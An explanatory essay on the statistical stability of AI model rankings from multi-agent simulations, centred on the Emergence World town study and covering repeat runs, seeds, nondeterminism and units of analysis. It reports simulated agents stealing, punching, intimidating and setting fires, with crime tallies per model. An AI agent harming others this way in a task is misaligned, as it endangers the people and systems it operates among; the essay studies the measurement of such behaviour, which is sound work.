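# How stable are AI model rankings drawn from multi-agent simulations?

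## What does a simulation claim when it ranks AI models?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program that puts several AI agents into a shared setting, such as a town, a market or a game, and records how they interact. Each agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) running in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation and picks an action, a surrounding program carries out the action, and the model reads the result. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University put 25 such agents into a digital town called Smallville. The agents made friends and asked each other out for Valentine's Day, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026).

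Smallville ran on models from a single vendor, so there was nothing to rank. Researchers have since begun to run different companies' models in the same setting, which invites comparisons of whose agents stole, cooperated or survived. News outlets turn these comparisons into rankings of which model is safest. These rankings may not be stable, meaning that the models might come out in a different order if the researchers ran everything again. Statisticians have long worried about the same problem in league tables of hospitals and schools, where luck can move an institution many places in a year.

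### The Emergence World study

The most widely reported ranking of this kind comes from Emergence World, a simulated town that the New York startup Emergence AI presented in May 2026. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five copies of the town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Four copies had homogeneous populations, in which a single model drove all ten agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth had a mixed population, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

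The researchers kept the rest of the town the same in every copy. It has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and over 120 tools, which are commands an agent can issue, such as walking somewhere, voting, paying someone, publishing a blog post, hugging, punching or setting a building on fire. The same ten characters live in each copy, each with a fixed role such as risk researcher or community anchor. Each starts with three credits of the local currency and no memories. An agent's energy drains constantly, and recharging it costs credits. Agents earn credits by pitching their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent whose energy reaches zero takes no further part in the simulation. Town-hall proposals that win 70% approval take effect and can change the rules or the population, so agents can also vote to remove one another.

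The designers deliberately made crime tempting in the town. Every agent's instructions describe physical violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the arson tool's description labels it an extreme criminal act. But the same instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", one of the needs it has to keep up. The conflict mediator's role text includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's includes "take what you can". Akkil and colleagues count every successful punch, theft or arson as a crime, but not failed attempts.

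The table gives the survivors from the paper and the crime totals from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| World | Agents alive at the end (of 10) | Recorded crimes | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Ran to the end |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All agents dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All agents dead after about 4 days |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crime levelled off as agents died |
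| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |

GPT-5-mini's agents may have committed so few crimes partly because they neglected the actions that keep them alive, and dead agents can't commit crimes. The totals for Grok and Gemini are also hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* pointed out that the Grok agents committed their 183 crimes in only four days, while the Gemini agents had fifteen days to commit their 683. Both worlds averaged about 46 crimes a day.

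### Do the published counts agree?

The press mostly copied the blog post accurately. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gives the blog's figures for all four single-model worlds. Gizmodo gives the same figures and adds the figure of 352 for the mixed world. Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews report *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, rounds Gemini's total to "over 680" and otherwise matches the blog.

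The paper and the blog post match on who survived and on Claude's count of zero crimes. But the paper gives 237 crimes for the mixed world, about a third fewer than the blog post's 352. Akkil and colleagues do not comment on the difference.

A difference in definition probably explains some of the gap between the blog post's mixed-world figures and the paper's. Emergence AI's code repository for the project, also titled *Emergence World*, lists intimidation under safety and public order, next to arson and theft, while the paper's definition leaves it out. The paper does not follow its own definition consistently. It lists three violations for Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, and an appendix describes these as two thefts and one act of intimidation. It also gives two counts of the agent Flora's arsons, 28 in a table and 56 in the appendix. The two sets of mixed-world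 figures may also come from different runs.

A third total for the mixed world, 600, comes from a language model that the researchers used to label every logged action. It includes failed attempts, mere mentions of a crime and suspected lies, and the researchers report it for completeness but do not rely on it.

If the other totals are correct, the order in the table stays the same, because a mixed world with 237 crimes still falls between Grok and Gemini. But the three counts range from 237 to 600, even though they cover one small town where a computer logged events automatically, and that range doesn't yet account for chance.

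### The headline and the disclaimer

Fortune said in its headline that "Claude was the safest". IBTimes UK made a causal claim in its title, *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days*. In September, Live Science wrote in *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* that the models "were inclined to commit crimes", which describes a disposition rather than an event.

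Akkil and colleagues are much more careful, at least in places. They introduce the comparison as an illustration of what the platform can do, "not designed to rank models for production deployment". They write that they ran each configuration "several times", that the numbers varied between runs while the broad character of each world stayed the same, and that their figures show one representative run per world. Their limitations section opens with "Single-run claims, not model rankings", and they state there that they make no statistical claim about the order of the models. They add that the four models are cheaper variants, chosen to limit the cost of long runs, and that the vendors' flagship models might behave differently.

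The articles in Fortune, Euronews and Gizmodo don't mention the repeat runs. Angelo writes of five simulations and Desmarais of five separate worlds, as if each had happened only once. All three quote the company's blog post, which states just above the results that each configuration was run several times.

Not all of this is the journalists' fault. The blog post credits Claude Sonnet 4.6 with "the strongest social stability" some paragraphs before it says it makes no causal claims about the models. The repository describes the study as the same world and rules with "different minds". The paper's definition of its crime measure states that a high count under identical rules is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". That is a causal claim about the models, and it contradicts the paper's limitations section. A reporter who read only the definition would have had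 good grounds for the headline.

Emergence also has an interest in the outcome. It concludes from the study that autonomous AI needs "formally verified safety architectures", and Gizmodo noted that the company sells them. Wildly different worlds make a better advertisement for Emergence than overlapping ones. This is a reason to want the repeat runs published, though not to doubt the logs.

The remaining evidence is the authors' statement that each world's broad character was consistent from run to run. That may be enough to rank the models with the widest gaps between them in the table. If every Claude run ended near zero crimes and every Gemini run in the hundreds, we could rank those two for this town without any calculation. But the statement is hard to check because the paper does not give the number of runs or the range of results. The authors have released logs only for the representative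 runs, so an outsider can recount the crimes in those runs but cannot find out how much the other runs differed.

The claim that results were "consistent" also depends on loose labels. The researchers sorted each world by hand into one of five types, such as "stable deliberative governance" or "collapse". They defined collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating before the 15 days are up. By that test, the GPT-5-mini world (no survivors) and the mixed world (three survivors) both collapsed. But the researchers labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", a type whose definition requires an intact population, and put the mixed world in a category for complex cases. They acknowledge that the types overlap and say they chose the best fit. Still, with categories this loose, two runs could differ a good deal and get the same label.

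### Runs, averages and ranks

Describing how much the repeat runs might have differed requires a few terms from statistics, and Emergence World provides examples of most of them.

A *run* is one complete execution of a simulation, from its starting state to its end. The Grok world's four days were one run, and the Claude world's fifteen days were another. The *setup* is everything the researchers hold fixed across runs: prompts, rules, tools, roles, the world and its planned length. To compare models, they change the model and try to keep the setup the same, but they rarely manage this perfectly. In Emergence World, each agent's prompt includes the name of the model that powers it, so the prompt differs between worlds by at least that line.

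A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's random draws, so the program makes the same "random" choices each time it runs with that seed. In an agent simulation, a seed may fix the world, such as the weather or the order in which agents take turns, without fixing the language models' replies. Akkil and colleagues note that their platform can switch off its live news and weather feeds to make conditions repeatable, but that variation from the language models would remain.

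Suppose Emergence AI had run the Gemini world four times and counted 683, 520, 790 and 607 crimes. The company has published only the first total, so the other three are invented. The *mean* is the sum of the totals divided by the number of runs, 2,600 / 4 = 650.

The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically fall from the mean. Calculating it involves squaring each run's distance from the mean of 650, adding up the squares, dividing the total by the number of runs minus one, and taking the square root. For these four runs, the result is about 115 crimes. With a single run, the divisor is zero, so the standard deviation can't be calculated. One representative run therefore gives no information about the spread between runs, even if the researchers logged thousands of actions in it.

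The *standard error* estimates how far the mean of these four runs is likely to fall from the mean of an endless series of runs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 115 / √4, or about 57. People often confuse the two, but adding runs shrinks only the standard error. It doesn't shrink the standard deviation because the town remains just as unpredictable.

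The number under the square root is the number of runs, not the number of agents, because the ten agents in each run influence each other and so aren't ten separate tests of a model. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent in the town that receives a hug tends to hug others within the hour, and that crimes spread in the same way.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. If one repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean. With four runs, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side of the mean of the runs, provided the results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The multiplier is large because four runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For the invented Gemini runs, the interval is 650 plus or minus 182, or 468 to 832 crimes.

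The margin of error depends on the number of runs, which the paper gives only as "several times". With the same standard deviation of 115, the margin would be about 285 crimes on either side for three runs and about 82 for ten. Readers don't know whether 115 is close to the real spread either. A bell curve is also doubtful for some of the worlds. If a town's population sometimes dies out early and sometimes survives, its crime totals would form two clusters, with a mean between them that matches no actual run.

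A model's *rank* is its position in a list of all the models sorted by score. It depends on the other models' scores as much as on the model's own, and it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. In the blog's totals, first and second place differ by two crimes, and fourth and fifth differ by 331.

Ranks can also easily change from one run to the next. Suppose a second model, B, has four runs in the same town that end with 480, 700, 560 and 620 crimes. Its mean is 590, somewhat better than the mean of the invented Gemini results. But if one run for each model were picked at random and published, 6 of the 16 possible pairings would show B with more crimes than Gemini. A newspaper reporting one of those six would rank the two models in the wrong order, even if every number in the article were correct.

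Picking a representative run should work better than picking one at random if the researchers use a sensible rule, such as taking the run with the middle crime total. Akkil and colleagues do not state their rule. A run can also be typical in its number of survivors but unusual in its number of crimes, so calling it "representative" means little without naming the measure.

### What the ranking is about

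"Claude was the safest" can refer to one run, to Claude's average over repeated runs of the same setup, or to Claude's behavior in general. The same table can be excellent evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another.

The sentence can be read as a report of what happened in a single run. In the run that Emergence AI chose to show, the Claude agents committed no punches, thefts or arsons and the Gemini agents committed hundreds. This reading needs no confidence interval because it involves no inference beyond those events. The counts can be wrong, as the mixed world's totals show, but anyone with the logs and a clear definition of a crime can settle them. Most sentences in the news reports also describe a single run, including the half of Fortune's headline about Grok's crimes and its extinction within four days.

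A model's average over repeated runs of this setup is a different quantity, and nobody can observe it directly. It is the value the mean would approach if Emergence AI kept restarting the same town with the same model, and each run gives a noisy estimate of it. The terms introduced on the previous pages describe this quantity. Statisticians who ask whether a ranking is stable usually mean the order of these averages, and so does an engineer who wants to know whether swapping one model for another would reduce crime in this town. The paper's remark that the worlds kept their character across runs is about these averages, and it gives no numbers. The remark is probably enough to rank Claude against Gemini, but it does little to settle the order of Grok and the mixed world, with 183 crimes against either 237 or 352.

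Readers of a headline are likely to come away with a view of a model's conduct in general, meaning how it behaves across the whole range of situations in which people might use it. "Inclined to commit crimes" is explicitly a claim about this. Measuring general conduct requires choosing which situations count and how much weight each gets, and no ranking from a single town is based on such a choice. Emergence World is one setup, with one constitution, one cast of ten characters and one set of prompts that offers punching as a route to influence. A thousand runs would measure each model's average in that town almost perfectly but would still cover only one town. Even within the study, conduct depended on the setting, since the Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed a few when mixed with other models' agents.

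News coverage broadens the claim further by referring to Claude and Grok, which are product families whose members change every few months. From these families, the study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the version of Grok 4.1 Fast without extended reasoning. In its repository, Emergence AI announces a second season of the town with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. If the ranking changes in that season, the cause could be the new models or chance variation between runs. Telling these apart would require the run-to-run figures that the company left out of its report on the first season.

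## Why do identical runs end differently?

Akkil and colleagues restarted the same simulated town with the same model and got different numbers each time. Some of this variation comes from the language model, and some from the computers that run it, the simulated world or the company that sells the model. Many of the initial differences are tiny, such as a single changed word, but they can lead to different endings because agents react to what they and others have already done.

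### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program called the decoder picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the probabilities again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order has a probability of 64%, escalating the case 20%, asking for clarification 14% and denying the request 2%. The decoder usually draws at random according to these probabilities, so about 36% of runs would start with an action other than looking up the order.

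A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. In the toy example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order from 64% to 87%. At temperature 0, the decoder always takes the most likely token.

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting that should make it repeat itself exactly. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. An agent's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason replies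 vary at temperature 0.

Rounding matters only where the choice between tokens is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that hardware and batching have almost no effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found few divergences across thousands of replies from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds, and these were concentrated at a small number of positions in the text. But agents in a long simulation write a lot of text. If rounding changed one token in 10,000 and the agents wrote 100,000 tokens, the chance of a run with no changes would be about 1 in 22,000.

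Live inputs add variation from outside the model. The agents in Emergence World can read real news and web pages, and the town's weather follows New York's. Akkil and colleagues put all five worlds on the same weather and news schedules, which makes the comparison between models fairer. They don't say whether the repeat runs followed those schedules. If not, agents in a later run would have read different headlines.

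The order of turns matters when agents compete. If two agents want to steal a third agent's last credit, whichever acts first gets it. A simulation may draw the order at random, or it may let each agent act as soon as its reply arrives, so that the order depends on how busy the provider's servers are.

Finally, a provider can change the model, or the software that runs it, without customers noticing. Even downloadable models have performed differently depending on which company hosts them. Providers also retire old versions. xAI has retired the version of Grok used in the Emergence World study, so *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) used a later one when rebuilding the town.

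### What a seed fixes

Several of these sources don't involve a random draw, so setting a seed doesn't control them. The table follows Hydari and Iqbal's classification, with the order of turns added.

| Source of variation | Does a seed fix it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of tokens | Yes, if everything else about the model call stays the same | Temperature 0, which removes the draw |
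| Hardware and batching | No | Running the model on one's own machines with special settings |
| Live news, weather and web pages | No | Recording the inputs and replaying them |
| Order of turns | Only if the program draws the order at random | A fixed order |
| Changes by the provider | No | A downloaded copy of the model |

A reported seed may control less of a simulation than readers assume. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), a global seed controls the initial shuffling of skills among agents, but the model samples its replies at temperature 0.7, so they can vary between runs with the same seed. The researchers repeated each condition five times to account for this variation.

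Anyone can repeat a simulation exactly by running an open model on their own hardware and accepting slower replies. This helps with finding errors and checking someone else's result. But a repeatable result is no more likely to be typical, because ten runs of a repeatable simulation with the same seed produce ten copies of one observation. To learn how much a model's outcomes vary, researchers have to change the seed.

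### How a small difference grows

An agent reads the result of each action before it writes again, so one different token can change everything it reads from then on.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much identical runs differ for single agents that fix software bugs. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests that check each fix. They combined three models with two *scaffolds* (the programs that turn a model into an agent) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An apparent improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be luck, so the researchers recommend repeated runs.

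Identical runs still ended differently at temperature 0. Across ten runs with one scaffold, the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Temperature 0 can also change how well a model performs. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0. A researcher who uses temperature 0 to get steadier results may therefore rank models on behavior that their users rarely see.

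The attempts diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview, two attempts at the same problem first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

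Averaging over 500 problems hides most of this variation. DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold solved about 53% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly 37% of them. All ten agents in a simulated town share a single history, so one run is more like one attempt at a single problem than an average over 500. I expect its outcome to vary far more than a benchmark score does.

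In a simulated town, other agents also read the reply. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes how an agent's output can become a message, an action or a memory that enters later interactions. Emergence World automatically records what each agent observes, and agents also give one another labels such as collaborator or rival. A punch on the first day can therefore still influence how the victim votes in the second week. Akkil and colleagues report that small first-day differences in tool use and communication grew into qualitatively different behavior by then, though they don't measure how fast the differences grew.

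### Committees that drift apart

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured how fast runs move apart in a much simpler setting. They used the *Lyapunov exponent*, an idea from the study of chaotic systems. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance d₀ apart, and their distance after t steps is roughly d₀ × e^(λt), then λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The copies move apart if λ is positive and come together if it is negative. With λ = 0.07, for example, the distance doubles about every ten steps.

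The researchers wrote twelve policy questions, on subjects including immigration, health and climate, each with three possible answers. Committees of five agents discussed each question for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and divided its support among the three answers, for example 50%, 30% and 20%. The committee's position in that round was the average of the five agents' figures.

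The researchers ran each committee about 20 times, measured the distance between the positions of every pair of runs, and averaged these distances. They estimated λ as the slope of the logarithm of this average from round 3 to round 20. The table shows the results for one question about health policy, with all models at temperature 0. The last column is calculated from λ.

| Committee | λ | Growth in distance from round 3 to round 20 |
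|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Giving the agents different roles, such as chairing the discussion or speaking for people's rights, increased instability, and so did mixing models from different companies. Doing both produced less instability than mixing models alone. Each town in Emergence World gives its agents roles, and one also mixes models, but these results provide no simple rule for guessing which town is least predictable.

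The evidence on mixing is also weaker than it looks in the table. The single-model committee ran entirely on GPT-4.1-mini, while the mixed one ran four of its five agents on other models, so one erratic model could have raised λ even if mixing itself had no effect. λ also measures how fast the distance between runs grows, not how large it is, so a committee whose runs differ widely from the start can have a low λ. Shimao and colleagues present λ as a practical index of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

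A provider's computers can also introduce new variation in every round, so runs could grow apart because of this noise instead of the discussion. To rule this out, the researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics processor with settings that gave identical results when the same input was rerun. They then slightly changed the wording or formatting of each question without altering its meaning. The committees still drifted apart over the rounds and often reached different decisions. When the agents voted once without discussion, their decisions often depended less on the wording, which suggests that discussion magnifies small differences.

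The agents' memory seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers let agents read only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen, λ fell for all four questions they tested.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, a follow-up on a similar committee, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the points where runs diverge. At selected tokens, they disturbed the internal numbers the model uses to compute its next token, by amounts from zero to the full size of those numbers. When the two most likely tokens were nearly tied, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. More than half of these changes came from the largest disturbance, and without it the text changed in 270 of 4,480 trials. When one token was clearly the most likely, the text did not change in any of 2,560 trials, even under the largest disturbance.

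The researchers followed 15 of the changed replies to the end of the discussion. The text remained different in all 15, but the committee reached a different decision in only three. Because the researchers selected these cases, the result doesn't tell us how often decisions change in general, but it does show that a difference in wording doesn't always change the outcome.

### Debates that settle down

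Repeated interaction can also bring runs closer together. In *Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations*, Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues had two or three agents debate deliberately neutral choices, such as left hand or right hand. They used small models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, and typically ran each debate 50 times, with 40 rounds per run. They represented the balance of opinions in each run as a point in a triangle or square and measured how widely the points from repeated runs scattered.

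With two agents and two opinions, the scatter shrank for all four models. It fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for the larger Llama model and from 0.35 to 0.25 for the smaller one. With three agents and three opinions, it fell to 0.03 for the larger Llama but grew from 0.14 to 0.24 for the smaller one.

The scatter shrank partly because each point is an average of all replies so far, and averages of more replies vary less. If the replies in a debate were independent, averaging alone would have cut the scatter by a factor of about 4.5 between turns 2 and 40. In the two-sided debates it fell by much less, probably because a debate that leaned to one side tended to keep leaning that way.

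Even two models from the same family varied by very different amounts from run to run, and for rankings this difference matters more than the general trend. If it also holds for the larger models in simulated towns, researchers need repeat runs of every model they compare, because repeating only the Claude world wouldn't show how steady the Grok world is.

### Larger groups can be easier to predict

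The committees and debates had at most five agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups ranging from a few agents to many thousands. At each step of their naming game, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last five encounters, and nobody asks them to agree on a word as a group.

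Calling a language model for every choice would have been too slow for the largest groups, so the researchers worked out how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and let simulated agents draw from those probabilities. The results closely matched those from running the language models directly.

Almost all groups eventually agreed on a single word. When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose with group size.

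| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

In a small group, a few early chance choices can put either word ahead, and the other agents then copy that word. In a large group, these chance choices mostly cancel out, and the model's own tendencies decide the result. Above a critical size, every run that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The critical size was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A few large Llama groups never agreed.

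Flint and colleagues found that adding agents made outcomes more predictable, while Shimao and colleagues found that discussion among agents made them less predictable. A likely explanation is that the number of agents who see each reply differs. In Shimao's committees, an unusual argument goes into a transcript that every agent reads. In Flint's naming game, an unusual word reaches only one partner, and its effect is diluted in a large group.

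In a town like Emergence World, agents talk in pairs but also post on a public billboard and vote in a town hall. It's unclear whether such a town has a critical size. If it does, ten agents may well be below it, as in the GPT-4o example, where more than a quarter of the ten-agent runs settled on the less common word.

### Survival, collapse and the misleading average

Runs of the naming game rarely end with half the group using each word, because the more members use a word, the more reason the others have to use it too. Once everyone uses the same word, nobody has a reason to change. This is an *absorbing state*, meaning one that the system can't leave. An ending's *basin of attraction* is the set of conditions from which the system heads towards that ending. A tiny difference between runs can change the ending if they are near the boundary between two basins, but not if they are far from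 it.

A simulated town can work the same way. Dead agents stay dead, and each death may make the next more likely, for instance if the dead agent had been sharing credits with its neighbors. If agents help one another early on, most of them may survive to the end. Most runs would then end with nearly everyone alive or nearly everyone dead.

Akkil and colleagues write that outcomes "cluster rather than spread", but they base this on one run for each of five worlds. Those runs show that different worlds ended in different states, but not how often a single model would end in each. They also report that each world kept its broad character across runs, which suggests that a model usually ends in the same state. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and used seeds to fix the world's random choices, but not the model's replies. Of three runs under identical rules, one survived with 33 crimes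 and the other two collapsed with hardly any.

A mean and a standard deviation describe such results badly. Suppose a model's town collapses in seven of ten runs, after about 180 crimes each time, and survives in the other three, with about 690 crimes each. The mean is 333 crimes and the standard deviation is about 246. Every run is more than 150 crimes away from the mean, and a reader couldn't tell from either number that the town usually collapses.

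A small number of runs can be even more misleading. If the true chance of collapse is 70%, all four runs in a set of four will end in collapse about 24% of the time. The researchers would see four totals close to 180, calculate a tiny standard deviation, and publish a narrow confidence interval that doesn't contain the true mean.

It would be clearer to report how often each ending occurs and how many crimes occur in those runs. In this example, 70% of the towns collapse after about 180 crimes and 30% survive with about 690. Reporting the endings separately also shows a flaw in ranking models by average number of crimes. If the town collapsed in nine runs out of ten instead of seven, the mean would fall from 333 crimes to 231, and the model would look safer because its agents died more often.

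## What counts as one observation, and how much of a score is luck?

Akkil and colleagues counted 8,168 actions and three crimes by the two Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed town, and 2,277 actions and ten crimes by the three Grok agents. These actions can't be treated as separate tests of the models, because one agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten Grok crimes, and all five agents lived in the same town and reacted to the same neighbors. If the actions were separate tests, the gap between the two crime rates (0.04% and 0.44%) would be strong evidence of a difference between the models, since it is almost three times its standard error.

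The strength of a study's evidence depends on how many independent observations it contains. That number depends on what counts as one observation, which statisticians call the *unit of analysis*. For a claim about how a model behaves in a simulated town, the unit is normally one run of the simulation.

### Ten agents with one history

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a mistake called *pseudoreplication* that beginners often make when they simulate computer networks. They record the delays of a million packets and calculate a standard error as if they had a million observations. If all the packets came from one run, with one network layout and one seed, they have a single observation that they measured a million times. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to find the level at which the experiment draws new conditions and summarize each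 unit at that level with one number.

In Emergence World, each day begins with the grudges, debts and burnt buildings left from the day before, and only a restart gives fresh conditions. Ten agents over 15 days make 150 agent-days, but these are not independent observations, because one early fight can affect nearly all of them.

A diagram in the Emergence World paper labels the agent "the unit of analysis". That works for studying who did what within one town. The paper's table of crimes by agent shows, for example, that two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of its 237 crimes, while the third committed only three. In a comparison of models, though, treating each agent as a separate observation counts the town's shared history many times. Akkil and colleagues themselves argue that safety researchers should study the whole system of agents, environment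 and feedback loops instead of the model in isolation, and each run is one observation of that system.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether copies of one model stay the same when they interact. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model the same instructions, except that half received one private briefing on how to divide a budget and half received another. The copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds in some runs and didn't talk in others. Every copy took a ten-question personality test at the start and end. Summed over five traits, their answers moved by an average of 1.6 to 1.7 points when they talked and 0.7 to 0.8 points when they didn't.

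Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one independent observation, however many agents it contains. The conclusion is sound, but the personality test is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Agents that spent the 30 rounds writing alone also moved by 1.4 to 1.5 points, and the remaining difference between them and the interacting agents could easily be chance. Agents can also all change without becoming more alike, so the correlation between agents in the same run is a more direct measure of dependence. That correlation was low, between −0.08 and 0.13. It is probably higher for crime in a simulated town, where an agent that is punched has a reason to punch back, but Akkil and colleagues don't report it.

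### How much ten agents are worth

Even when agents influence each other, ten of them can provide more information than one. The *design effect* measures how much more. It is the actual variance of an estimate (its standard error squared) divided by the variance it would have if all observations were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) credits the idea to Kish, who developed it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters.

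Suppose each of m agents in a run gets a score, such as its number of crimes. Part of the variation in these scores comes from the run, because in a violent run every agent tends to commit more crimes. The rest is particular to each agent. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the run's share of the total variance σ². Averaging over the m agents divides the agents' own part of the variance by m. It leaves the run's part as it was, because all the agents have that part in common. The variance of the average is therefore

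ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the agents were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. The design effect is the ratio of the actual variance to this value, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative. For ten agents and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the ten agents are as informative as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones.

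| ρ | Worth of 10 agents | Worth of 100 agents | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the highest correlation gave a design effect of 1.91, so the eight agents provided as much information as about four independent ones. Other kinds of repetition add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined language models that rated the same item ten times. The correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt, so the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

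The upper limit in the table assumes that ρ stays the same as the group grows. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the design effect to teams of agents that talk before they answer, and allows ρ to fall as teams get larger. If ρ does fall, the total information keeps growing with team size, though more slowly than the number of agents.

What counts as one observation can determine whether a result looks conclusive. In *ODD+LLM* (2026), populations of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played a naming game similar to that of Flint and colleagues. In 20 runs with the same settings, they settled on the name M in 35% of runs and on Q in about two-thirds. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so these runs don't establish that the population favors Q. Each run took about 200 calls to the model, and treating all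 4,000 calls as independent would make the same split look conclusive. Individual answers also didn't predict the group's behavior well. When the researchers gave the model invented memories and asked it for single choices, M came out as the stronger name.

Runs can also share starting conditions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) uses 468 runs but only three seeds, and each seed fixes the agents' dispositions, opening opinions and speaking order. The study therefore has far fewer than 468 independent sets of starting conditions.

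The worked example assumes a ρ of 0.5. Estimating ρ requires comparing the variation between runs with the variation within them, so it takes more than one run.

### Why one run per model isn't enough

A model's score in a single run is the sum of three parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + run effect

The *model effect* is the difference between a model's true average score and the average of all the models. The *run effect* is the difference between the model's score in one run and its own true average. If researchers run each model only once, they see only the sum of the two effects.

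The crime totals for Emergence World fit two explanations equally well. Each world might repeat its total in every run, or all five worlds might have the same true average and differ only by chance. Records of individual agents can't distinguish these cases, because all the agents in a run share its run effect. The only reason to think pure chance is unlikely is the researchers' remark that each world kept its broad character.

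### Separating the model from luck

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter use the same equation for exam results in *League tables and their limitations*. A pupil's score is the sum of an overall mean, a school effect and a remainder for the pupil. Statisticians call this a *variance-components model*, where "model" means a statistical description. In the AI version, the language model replaces the school and the run replaces the pupil. A school usually has far more pupils than a language model has runs, so individual luck averages out better in school tables.

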